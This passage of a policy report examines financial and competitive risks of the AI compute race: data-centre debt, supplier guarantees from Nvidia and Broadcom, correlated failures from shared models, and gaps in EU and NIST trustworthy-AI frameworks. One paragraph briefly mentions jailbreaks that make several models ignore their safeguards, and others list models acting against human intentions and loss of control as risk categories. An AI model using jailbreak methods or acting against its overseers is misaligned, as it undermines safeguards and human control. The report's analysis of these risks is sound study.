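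A data-centre firm can get into trouble even if all its tenants pay. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI and companies have to pay an extra 3.5 percentage points to borrow. Suppose the firm pays only interest on its loan, at 7%, and has to replace the loan during such a crisis. At 10.5%, its payments rise by half, and its income falls from 1.3 times those payments to 0.87 times. One developer's default could therefore frighten lenders and hurt data centres that never rented to it. This may have begun on a small scale. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, have become choosier about AI projects.

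The debt can also outlast whatever it paid for. Most borrowing for AI infrastructure has had terms of more than ten years, and most of it has paid for buildings and their facilities. But a data centre that can't support the latest chips may lose its value much sooner, and the chips age even faster. If a company repays a $10 billion chip loan in equal instalments over ten years and the chips stop earning money after five, it still owes $5 billion. The Bank of England calls the evidence on chips' useful lives mixed, because shortages have kept older ones in demand. When the new chip and memory factories open, that demand may fall, which would affect many borrowers at once.

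### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the company's chips. The chip company reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Economists call such arrangements *circular financing*. This can work out well if the developer later earns enough from its products. If the developer fails, the chip company loses both its investment and a customer, and its earlier sales will have been a poor guide to demand.

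Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in the company developing OpenAI's planned data-centre campus in Ohio and guaranteeing up to $105 billion, according to Sridharan and Raghavendra M.'s *The Guarantor of Last Resort*, which draws on Nvidia's August filing. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia hardware, and each new generation of that hardware could bring Nvidia $150–200 billion in sales. Nvidia also promises some smaller cloud companies that it will pay for a minimum share of their capacity if other customers don't, which gives their lenders some assurance.

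Guarantees protect lenders by moving the loss to the guarantor. But lenders would probably call on Nvidia when demand for AI had fallen and Nvidia was selling fewer chips, a problem bankers call *wrong-way risk*. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $118 billion, and it had paid nothing on them by November, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026). This maximum is only about 10% more than Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter, so the company could probably survive the whole loss if its sales held up.

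Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, has gone further for Anthropic. In June 2026 it helped arrange $35 billion of chip financing by guaranteeing the later value of about 85% of it, and it then covered a little under three quarters of a $63 billion deal. The two guarantees cover roughly $76 billion. These figures come from *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

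Nvidia has tried to limit its own exposure. After the *Journal* reported that Nvidia might back the Ohio project with $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell 5% in a day, and the company halved its initial commitment. It then signed an agreement with several investment firms to raise $500 billion for its customers. The agreement doesn't oblige the firms to raise any money, and by late November they had raised none. The obstacle is that Nvidia offers to guarantee at most 25% of a project's cost, and lenders want more.

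Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, warned that many smaller cloud companies would lose access to capital without such guarantees. Apollo helps arrange these loans and would benefit from larger guarantees, but the stalled negotiations suggest he is right about the weakest borrowers. The fall in Nvidia's share price shows that investors can restrain this kind of lending before a crisis.

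### How far the borrowing has spread

Central banks' warnings have become more specific as AI companies have borrowed more. The Bank of England warned in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. In a research note later that month, the Bank judged that a fall in AI share prices wouldn't necessarily have severe consequences, but that debt could make the damage worse, according to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025).

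The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected companies to raise about half of this from outside investors, mostly as debt.

By July 2026 the Bank could measure how AI companies' share of corporate borrowing had grown. *Hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest data-centre networks, owed 3% of outstanding US-dollar debt in the investment-grade market, where companies unlikely to default borrow, at the end of 2025. By early May they accounted for over 15% of that market's new borrowing for the year. The shift was greater in the high-yield market, where riskier companies borrow. AI borrowers owed 1% of the debt in one leading index at the end of 2025, but raised 41% of new US high-yield debt in 2026, excluding loans that replaced old ones.

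In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress had become more likely to spread from one area to another. The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* puts AI-related borrowing worldwide at about $450 billion.

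The largest number in the November report, just over $4 trillion, is the total exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as existing debt. Many of these commitments are for useful things, and some of the guarantees will never cost the companies anything, so the total is a poor estimate of what they could lose.

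The International Monetary Fund has warned that rising debt among AI companies and their investors could amplify financial instability. IMF official Jason Wu told CNBC that the economy and financial markets were "standing on the same leg", according to Business Today's *Could an Nvidia crash trigger another 2008 style financial crisis?*. AI spending supports economic growth and share prices, so a sharp cut would hurt both, and each decline could then worsen the other.

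### When many businesses use the same model

A financially sound developer can also cause trouble if its service fails. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to decide which patients to see first, and each hospital's system fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital has a problem on an average day, and its neighbours can take its patients. The chance that more than ten systems fail on the same day is less than one in 100 million. If all 100 hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a day, but the failures all happen on the same three or four days a year, when no neighbour can help.

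Most real cases fall between these extremes. If each system fails with probability p and the failures of any two have a correlation of ρ, the share of n hospitals that fail on a given day has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))).

If each hospital has a 1% chance of being affected and the risks are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the share affected is about 1 percentage point for 100 hospitals and 0.1 for 10,000, so the share varies less in a larger group. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points for both groups, because adding hospitals doesn't reduce the risk they share.

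Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar result for AI agents built on one model. A fault in the shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. The two economists work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the theory to real data for later work, so the paper does not show how dangerous today's sharing of models is.

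Switching between developers doesn't always remove the correlation. Two models may run in the same data centre, or the same attack may work on both. ALLAI cites studies in which a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on several language models. The Bank of England warned in November that common technologies and providers were tying financial companies more closely together. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services had shown why a financial institution shouldn't rely on a single provider of critical software.

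Shared models can do damage even when they work as intended. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability. If many investors use similar models, they may all sell the same shares at once, and automated trading leaves people little time to interrupt the fall in prices. Testing each model separately could easily miss this problem because no model has malfunctioned.

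The race for compute makes shared dependence worse by leaving developers with little spare capacity. Suppose three developers each have 100 units of compute and use 85. If one goes offline, its customers need 85 units, but the other two developers have only 30 to spare, enough to serve about a third of them. A business that has arranged a backup may find thousands of others trying to use it at the same time. The remaining developers might be able to rent the failed company's chips after a bankruptcy, but a power cut or cyberattack might put those chips out of use too.

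But competition also reduces dependence, because customers of a monopoly would have no other developer to turn to. Companies already relied on a few large clouds before they used language models, so the AI race accounts for only part of the danger.

### When a supplier is also a rival

Customers can lose access to a model even when nothing has failed. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a company that makes an AI tool for programmers. SpaceX, which develops competing AI models, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, about eleven weeks later.

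Cursor had built part of its product on models from OpenAI, which also sold coding tools to programmers, and the purchase put Cursor under the same ownership as another of OpenAI's competitors. Cursor's customers, who had no part in the deal, would lose OpenAI's models in a tool they used every day. The effect would be limited, though, because programmers can use other models or get OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI.

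A similar decision could do more harm to a business that can't switch quickly. If a bank needs six months to test a new model for detecting fraud and gets eleven weeks' notice, it has to manage without one for about fifteen weeks or use one it hasn't fully tested. One bank in that position isn't a systemic risk, but if the supplier withdrew from an entire country or industry, all its customers there would face the gap at the same time.

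Competition makes developers more likely to cut off customers. Developers increasingly sell finished products as well as models, and one that is short of chips has a reason to serve its own products first. Customers who fear being cut off may respond by training their own models, which adds more bidders for compute. However, suppliers sometimes have good reasons to refuse service. For example, being able to cut off a customer who helps criminals can help limit dangerous uses of AI.

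### Are developers like the banks of 2008?

A company is *too big to fail* if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to rescue it. ALLAI expects the few providers of general-purpose AI to become too big to fail as their models spread through the economy, and it blames too-big-to-fail banks for the 2008 financial crisis.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had invested heavily in risky mortgages using loans, many of which they had to renew within days or weeks. When lenders lost confidence and stopped renewing the loans, the banks could not sell assets fast enough to replace the money. The belief that governments would rescue large banks probably encouraged some of the risk-taking, but it was one of several causes of the crisis.

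Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures US bank deposits, told CNBC that Nvidia isn't too big to fail "in a bank sense at all", because it has no depositors who might all withdraw their money and it makes products that would keep their value. She still thought its failure would be "a pretty seismic event" and wanted regulators to watch banks' exposure to AI companies.

Her argument applies less well to developers. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, so it depends on investors' confidence, as a bank does. If it lost that confidence, though, it would run out of money over months instead of hours, which would give the authorities and its customers more time. Its models could also keep running under a new owner, as long as somebody paid for the electricity and staff. But regulators make banks hold capital against losses and plan for their own failure.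 Developers face no comparable rules, so there would be more improvising if one collapsed.

ALLAI's main concern is that businesses in many sectors will depend on a few models, which makes a developer more like an electricity company than a bank. Cecchetti and colleagues treat this lack of substitutability as a source of systemic risk separate from heavy borrowing, so even a developer with no debt could cause widespread harm if it failed.

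Expecting a government rescue could also intensify the competition for compute. Suppose lenders see a 10% chance each year that a developer will default and cost them half their money. They would need an extra five percentage points of interest to cover the expected loss. If they think the government would rescue the developer half the time, they need only 2.5 points, which saves a developer with $50 billion of debt $1.25 billion a year. It could use the savings to bid for more compute. But lenders are pressing Nvidia for larger guarantees, which suggests they aren't counting on a rescue at the moment.

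### How money trouble could become a safety problem

A developer close to bankruptcy has a reason to gamble. Suppose it is worth $10 billion but owes $12 billion. If it carries on carefully, its lenders will take everything and its shareholders will get nothing. A rushed launch might raise its value to $16 billion or reduce it to zero, with equal probability. The launch lowers the company's average value from $10 billion to $8 billion, but it gives the shareholders an even chance of getting $4 billion. On average, the shareholders gain $2 billion and the lenders lose $4 billion.

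Shareholders in a healthy company would rather wait than take the same gamble. If the developer is worth $30 billion and owes $12 billion, its shareholders have $18 billion. After the launch they would have either $24 billion or $8 billion, an average of $16 billion. A large debt can therefore change how managers judge the same safety test, even if their rivals do nothing new. Neither calculation includes the harm to the public.

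A company in trouble would also look for savings, and one that couldn't pay its cloud bill might decide to monitor fewer of its AI agents. OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. Dismissing safety staff would be less tempting because it wouldn't save much, if Glass.ai's estimate that they make up about 3.4% of employees at four leading developers is roughly right.

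A developer's financial trouble could also weaken its security. Its most valuable property may be the files that hold its model's parameters, and nobody can recall those files once a thief has copied them. Security staff may leave a failing company before a new owner takes over the files. Its lenders might then sell the model to the highest bidder, who may be less careful with it than the developer was.

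These steps are plausible, but we lack direct evidence of them at AI developers. Financial trouble could also make AI safer for a while, because a company without money can't train a larger model. A wave of bankruptcies would probably make chips cheaper, which would help university researchers and independent evaluators as well as careless newcomers. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how hard safety becomes as AI systems improve.

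### Could the industry absorb the losses?

The largest technology companies could absorb large losses. Most hyperscalers have low debts and credit ratings of AA− or better, according to the Bank of England, and Alphabet raised almost $85 billion by selling shares in the second quarter of 2026. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, puts Nvidia's financial commitments at about $400 billion, Business Today reports. Those commitments wouldn't all fall due at once, and investors value the company at about $3.9 trillion.

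But that value isn't cash, and it would shrink in a crisis. More importantly, a strong company can pass trouble on without going bankrupt. Suppose the four largest spenders decide that AI is less profitable than they had hoped and cut their planned yearly spending of $730 billion by 30%. They become safer, but their suppliers lose $219 billion in yearly sales, and some of those suppliers have borrowed to expand. The Bank warned in July that a single shock could lower expected earnings across the whole AI supply chain, because so much of it depends on a few companies' investment plans.

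An investment bust can pass without a wider crisis. When internet shares collapsed after 2000, many investors lost money and many start-ups closed, but the banking system remained stable. Much of the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt companies had laid remained useful for decades. The housing bust did far more damage in 2008 because banks and households had borrowed so heavily against homes. The AI boom looked more like the internet boom while companies paid for data centres out of their profits, but each year of heavy borrowing makes it more like the housing boom. Chips also lose their value faster than cable, so investors would have less left to sell after a bust.

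In the Bank of England's July scenario of a severe bust, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, borrowing becomes more expensive and UK output drops by 2.2%. Costlier borrowing causes about half of the fall in output, and lower share prices cause about 36%. UK banks would cope, because they had already passed stress tests with worse economic conditions. But the wider economy would still suffer serious harm. For an economy of about £3 trillion, a 2.2% drop means roughly £66 billion of lost output in a year.

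The result is reassuring about British banks but less informative about American lenders or private credit funds. It also depends on government bond markets continuing to work normally, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if they didn't.

Markets went through a milder version in the autumn of 2026. Worries about AI companies helped push major share indices down by about 4–6% in three months, with limited effects on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A fall of that size can't show what a 45% fall would do. The Bank of England was confident enough to announce on 26 November, the day it published its latest warning, that it would lower the capital UK banks must hold, which should free about £100 billion for lending. Banks will then have slightly less capital to absorb losses, and lenders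 may struggle to work out how much they could lose if AI companies fail, because so much of the borrowing doesn't appear in those companies' own accounts.

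## Why do trustworthy-AI frameworks often leave out these causes?

Trustworthy-AI frameworks list the qualities an AI system should have, such as reliability and fairness. People who use them mostly examine a finished product and pay less attention to the pressures on the company that made it. The best-known of these lists leave out competition, as does the EU's list of sources of systemic risk. There are good reasons for some of these omissions. AI risk research as a whole does cover competition, and experts rate it among the most severe dangers.

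### What the two best-known lists judge

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, which influenced later EU policy. The list omits competition, which ALLAI, an organisation founded by three of the experts, proposed as a source of systemic risk in 2024.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, most of which overlap with the European requirements.

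| List | Quality | What an assessor would mainly examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Human agency and oversight | The system and the people operating it |
| EU | Technical robustness and safety | The system |
| EU | Privacy and data governance | The system and the company's handling of data |
| EU | Transparency | The system and the company's records |
| EU | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system |
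| EU | Societal and environmental well-being | The system's effects on others |
| EU | Accountability | The company |
| NIST | Valid and reliable | The system |
| NIST | Safe | The system |
| NIST | Secure and resilient | The system |
| NIST | Accountable and transparent | The system and the company |
| NIST | Explainable and interpretable | The system |
| NIST | Privacy-enhanced | The system and the company's handling of data |
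| NIST | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system |

None of the 14 qualities requires anyone to examine a market. The European requirement on well-being is the most relevant to the race for compute, because it covers the energy used to train a model. But a developer could meet it by running its data centres on wind power, even if it had promised to pay for far more computing power than it could afford.

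Both documents contain more than their lists. The European guidelines include a checklist that suggests tasks for a company's board, lawyers and purchasing staff. NIST's framework contains 72 recommended practices in four groups, according to Saeri and colleagues in their study of large companies. One group, Govern, which covers how an organisation runs itself, recommends a "safety-first mindset" and plans for the failure of a supplier's AI system. NIST also includes damage to the financial system and supply chains among the possible harms.

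These frameworks do cover organisations, but they give much less attention to why an organisation might change for the worse. A company could follow the recommended practices without ever asking whether a rival's launch had led it to shorten its tests.

### How a model can pass while the next one gets worse

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Tarn, tests its current model for twelve weeks in 6,000 long conversations. The model behaves well, and an auditor confirms that it has all 14 qualities. A rival then moves its own launch forward, and Tarn tests its next model for only five weeks, in 2,500 conversations.

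The next model has a flaw. In one long conversation in 2,000, it writes working attack code. The chance that n test conversations all miss the flaw is

(1 − 1/2,000)^n.

Tarn would miss it about 5% of the time with 6,000 conversations and about 29% of the time with 2,500. If Tarn misses it, the next model also gets a clean report, and an auditor who checks only the results will pass both models.

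The first model's certificate is still correct, but it contains no information about how Tarn will treat the next model. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to compare the two testing periods and ask why the second was shorter.

### What EU law counts as a source of risk

The AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", but it may also cover causes outside the model. Article 55 requires developers of models with these capabilities to assess and reduce systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That wording could cover a rushed development process.

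*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) defined sources of risk broadly enough to include events and the activities of people or organisations. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), lists the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 of its safety chapter. Both versions sort the sources into three groups.

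| Group | Entries in November 2024 | Entries in July 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 6 | 14 | Carrying out cyberattacks |
| How the model tends to behave | 7 | 10 | Acting against human intentions |
| The model's setting and other factors | 12 | 13 | How the developer releases it |

Neither the draft list of 25 entries nor the final list of 37 includes competition between developers, or a developer's budgets, deadlines, incentives or lines of authority. The nearest entry in the final list is "lack of appropriate infrastructure security", which can result from poor organisation. The drafters deal with organisation mainly through separate duties, such as promoting a healthy risk culture.

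The third group also became a little narrower. Its heading in the draft included the model's "socio-technical context", which the final Code describes as the context in which the model "is made available on the market". By the time a model reaches the market, competition has already had most of its effect on the tests.

Computing power and data do appear elsewhere in the final Code, where Samwald and colleagues suggest gathering information about a risk by, among other methods, studying rival models and forecasting trends in compute use and data availability. This would help a developer estimate how capable future models will be, but they don't suggest using the same information to check whether a shortage of chips is limiting the developer's own safety work.

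A developer could still add competition to its analysis, because the drafters say the list is not exhaustive. They also name concentration of power and threats to economic security as examples of risks to consider. But a company has little reason to volunteer a cause that makes its management look weak.

The omission may matter less when a race causes harm by producing a dangerous model. Every developer that signs the Code must assess four specific risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. A good enough assessment should reveal that a model makes one of these more likely, even if the developer doesn't identify the race as a cause. This reasoning doesn't apply to the second Tarn, whose model was safe but whose debts brought down other companies.

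### How often researchers mention competition

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 existing classifications of AI risk and sorts their 1,725 entries under 24 headings. One heading, "competitive dynamics", covers races that lead to unsafe AI. It appears in 21% of the classifications and accounts for 1% of the entries.

The average document covers 8 of the 24 headings, so a heading with average coverage would appear in about a third of the documents. Competition therefore gets less attention than most risks. It appears in far fewer documents than the risk of AI systems being unreliable or not very capable (56%), but in more than the risks from AI systems interacting with one another (7%). A 2024 NIST document covers ten headings but not competition, while one from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, does include it.

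Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases in April 2024, used software to put the most promising results first, and added documents that experts suggested up to December 2025. Their exclusion rules probably lowered the count for competition. The rules excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so a paper entirely about AI races, such as *Racing to the Precipice*, wouldn't qualify. They also excluded documents that discussed the sources of risk only in general terms.

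Even a document that met the rules could discuss competition without adding to the count. The interim *International AI Safety Report* (2024), led by Yoshua Bengio, describes competition between developers as a factor behind many risks. Slattery and colleagues include the report but record nothing for it under competitive dynamics. Someone counting risks can easily miss a cause discussed in a separate chapter.

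The count also gives a little-read preprint the same weight as a government framework. The 21% is best read as a rough measure of how often people who write lists of AI risks include competition, and it probably understates how often they discuss it.

### How experts rate it

Experts take competition much more seriously than its place in these lists suggests. In the Delphi study described earlier, it tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity score.

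Not all of the 272 experts rated the risk from competition, however. Saeri and colleagues asked people to rate only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Specialists in AI races may be unusually worried about them. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most popular choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

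The experts also thought competition was one of the easier dangers to reduce. They estimated that practical countermeasures would lower its chance of causing a catastrophe by about ten percentage points, to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate has more room to fall, so this may not mean that countermeasures work especially well against competition.

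The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers directly invited 826 people, of whom about 20% took part, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the experts. Forecasting researchers have also found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do.

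The survey listed causes, such as competition, alongside harms, such as cyberattacks. If competition leads a developer to release a model that criminals use for a cyberattack, one expert might count the damage under competition and another under cyberattacks. The two estimates therefore can't be added together, and the estimate for competition doesn't show how much harm would be prevented by ending it.

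The study also contains a small example of competition being left out. Its abstract names competition among the five most severe risks, but its executive summary lists only the other four as the "highest-severity risks". One of these, false information, had a lower average score than competition. The omission may have been an editing mistake, but an official who read only the summary wouldn't learn that the experts had rated competition level with the top risk.

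### What companies write about it

In their study of company documents, Saeri and colleagues found that none of the 100 largest listed companies acknowledged the danger of racing, while 41% acknowledged discrimination and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks.

The estimate for the 1,000 largest companies is 0.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 4.9%. It is based on a single company outside the top 100, which counts as nine because the researchers sampled one in nine of the companies ranked 101 to 1,000.

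Most of these companies have no AI race to report because they don't develop general-purpose AI. A supermarket chain that buys a chatbot isn't hiding anything if it doesn't discuss how competition affects the chatbot's developer. The most relevant companies are the 13 in the top 100 that do develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Alibaba. None of them acknowledged the risk either, which is more significant, though the sample is small.

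The method could also miss relevant statements, such as a company's discussion of pressure to launch early, because the researchers classified only passages that contained certain words about AI and its risks.

Across all the risks except AI welfare, there was no clear relationship between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies seem to be silent about many severe risks, so their silence about competition needs no special explanation. For example, none of the top 100 companies acknowledged power centralisation either.

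### Why the causes drop out

Much of the AI Act is modelled on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers have to show that their products meet certain requirements, and inspectors can take a product from a shop and check it, but nobody can check a market this way. The Code's safety chapter also covers only models and the companies that provide them, so rivalry between those companies is hard to include.

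NIST's framework isn't law, so this legal tradition can't explain its list. But a similar problem arises because NIST wrote the framework for individual organisations. A useful requirement has to be something a company can carry out, and no single company can end the competition. If regulators told Tarn to remove competitive pressure, it could comply only by leaving the market or making a deal with its rivals.

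That is a good reason to leave out contextual dynamics, but not organisational ones. Tarn can't decide when its rival launches, but it decides how many weeks to test, who can shorten the tests, and whether its managers earn a bonus for launching on time.

Causes are also harder to prove than results. Suppose that 2% of launches normally contain a serious flaw, and that competitive pressure doubles this to 4%. A researcher would need about 1,100 launches under pressure and another 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The leading developers make far too few launches for that. The risk could double without a regulator ever having enough data to show it, but the regulator could show in a few weeks that a particular model writes attack code.

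Frameworks may also leave out these causes partly because of how people divide up the subject. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public page for the risk database, puts competition under socioeconomic and environmental risks, but puts unreliable models and models that pursue their own goals under AI system safety. Engineers who test models might reasonably leave competition to economists, while economists might leave model safety to engineers.

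Finally, companies help write the rules. The European expert group included employees of Google and IBM. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, complained in 2019 that industry dominated the group, which had dropped the term "red lines" for uses of AI that should be off limits. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society helped draft the Code, although its chairs were independent.

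There is little evidence that companies used this influence to keep competition out of the frameworks. Metzinger complained about prohibited uses, not competition. Before drafting of the Code began, the AI Office had already limited the sources of risk suggested in its questionnaire to models and how companies release them, so companies had no need to remove competition from the Code. They may also have had no reason to ask for its inclusion, but a habit of thinking about AI as a product explains the omission at least as well as lobbying.

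### The structural approach

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people usually explain harm from AI as either an accident, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, or misuse, in which someone deliberately uses it to do harm. Both explanations concentrate on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a *structural approach* that adds the conditions that made that step more likely, such as competition, incentives and the balance of power between countries.

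One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops. Zwetsloot and Dafoe connected this decision to pressure on the engineers to keep up with rival companies.

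Someone treating the crash as an accident would ask why the software didn't recognise a pedestrian in time. Someone using the structural approach would also ask why Uber was testing on public roads with the brakes set up that way, and whether its competitors faced the same temptation. If they did, fixing one car's software would not reduce the risk from the others.

The official investigation of the Uber crash shows how much such questions can realistically uncover. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. The investigators could establish these organisational failings from records and interviews. They didn't name competition as a cause, which would have been harder to establish.

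The main weakness of the structural approach is that almost any accident has some economic pressure in its background, so finding it doesn't show that it mattered. To show that, an investigator would have to compare Uber with similar companies under less pressure. Structural explanations can also excuse people too easily, since a manager who disabled a safety device could blame market pressure.

The approach is more useful when it leads to a specific prediction, such as that developers will test less before a rival's launch. It also helps in choosing a remedy. Saeri and colleagues argue in the Delphi study that technical safeguards in a model can't solve problems caused by market structure, such as the way access to powerful models brings further advantages.

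### The case for narrow tests

Defenders of the existing frameworks can point out that a good test makes the cause irrelevant. If an auditor requires 6,000 test conversations for every model, Tarn has to delay its launch whatever its rival does. The chance of missing the flaw goes back to 5%, and nobody has to prove that competition shortened the tests. This is the defenders' strongest argument, and it works well for dangers that regulators already know how to measure.

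It works less well for new ones. A fixed number of test conversations could be too few for a more capable model, or the tests could look for the wrong behaviour. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". As long as that is true, the result of a test depends partly on how much time and skill the developer puts into it, and competition can reduce both.

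Narrow tests are also fairer. If two developers submitted identical models and an auditor marked one down because its developer had more close rivals, identical products would get different grades. The Code also requires evaluations that other researchers can reproduce, and they would find it hard to reproduce a judgement about how much pressure a company was under.

Defenders of these frameworks can add that other authorities watch the market. Central banks already publish warnings about the debts behind data centres, so a test of a model's behaviour doesn't need to cover those debts. But neither competition authorities nor central banks normally check whether rivalry has made a company test its products less. Competition authorities usually try to protect rivalry because it lowers prices and improves products, and a central bank is unlikely to ask about testing before the company's loans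 are in danger.

A longer list could reduce safety. The final Code already has 37 sources of risk, and every new entry takes staff time that a developer could use for testing. A requirement on competition would not benefit the public if a company could meet it by writing a paragraph about its rivals.

These arguments justify leaving markets out of a test of an AI system, but they are weaker reasons for leaving out the developer's own organisation. An auditor can find out who shortened Tarn's tests, and whether anyone objected, without assessing the AI market. The Uber investigators did much the same, and NIST's Govern practices already cover a company's management.

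## What could reduce the risk, and what would it cost?

The measures that experts rate most highly let outsiders check a developer's safety work, so managers can't cut tests without anyone noticing. But these measures don't reduce the pressure from rivals. Rules that slow every close rival at once would, though they are harder to enforce, and companies that agree on them privately may break competition law. Neither approach would stop a bankrupt developer from harming its lenders and customers, so that risk needs separate financial safeguards.

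| Step towards harm | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's launch puts managers under pressure | Commitments that rivals match, or an agreed pace | Slower progress for customers, and a risk of collusion |
| Managers move staff and chips away from safety | A protected share of both | Less research on new products |
| A launch goes ahead despite a warning | Independent power to stop it, and outside evaluators | Some needless delays |
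| Staff keep a problem to themselves | Whistleblower protection | Leaks and mistaken reports |
| A few companies control compute and data | Public compute, shared data and scrutiny of supply deals | More companies in the race |
| One company's failure spreads | Disclosure of commitments, and plans for failure | More expensive borrowing |

### What experts expect to work

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to rate 27 measures, and 76 completed the survey. The specialists worked on AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Respondents judged whether each measure would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and serious threats to public health and safety, including chemical, biological and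 nuclear weapons. They also chose the ten measures they would combine.

Uuk and colleagues singled out eight measures. The table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed that each would work, across the four kinds of harm.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
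| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors | 59–79% |
| Danger limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

Almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten choices. They thought less of measures that a company carries out without independent oversight, such as devoting a large share of its staff and compute to safety.

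These ratings are probably too optimistic. Participants were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them, so the results are weak evidence about voluntary promises. Only 7.9% of participants worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. The survey had no questions about what the measures would cost. None of the 27 measures dealt with agreements between rivals, the supply of chips or developers' debts, though a few participants suggested related ideas, such as taxing technology companies to pay for outside safety work.

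### Protecting safety work inside a company

A developer can reserve staff and compute for safety before it divides up the rest. In the earlier example, reserving 5% of compute reduced the research teams' share by only about 6%. But OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that such a promise can easily fail when outsiders can't see the budget and nobody has defined what counts toward the promised amount.

The EU's Code of Practice addresses this only loosely. In it, Samwald and colleagues wrote that a developer's management bodies should oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and compute to the people responsible for systemic risk. The amounts must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code sets no minimum. A developer that cut safety's share from 5% to 3.5% could argue that the smaller share was still appropriate.

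A fixed minimum would be easier to check but also easier to game. If the law required 10% and a company spent 6% on safety, it could relabel another 4% as safety work. Developers might also respond to better safety research by moving faster. In Gan's model, this offsets 26–34% of the reduction in risk from more productive safety research.

**Authority to stop a launch.** Under the Code, a developer divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

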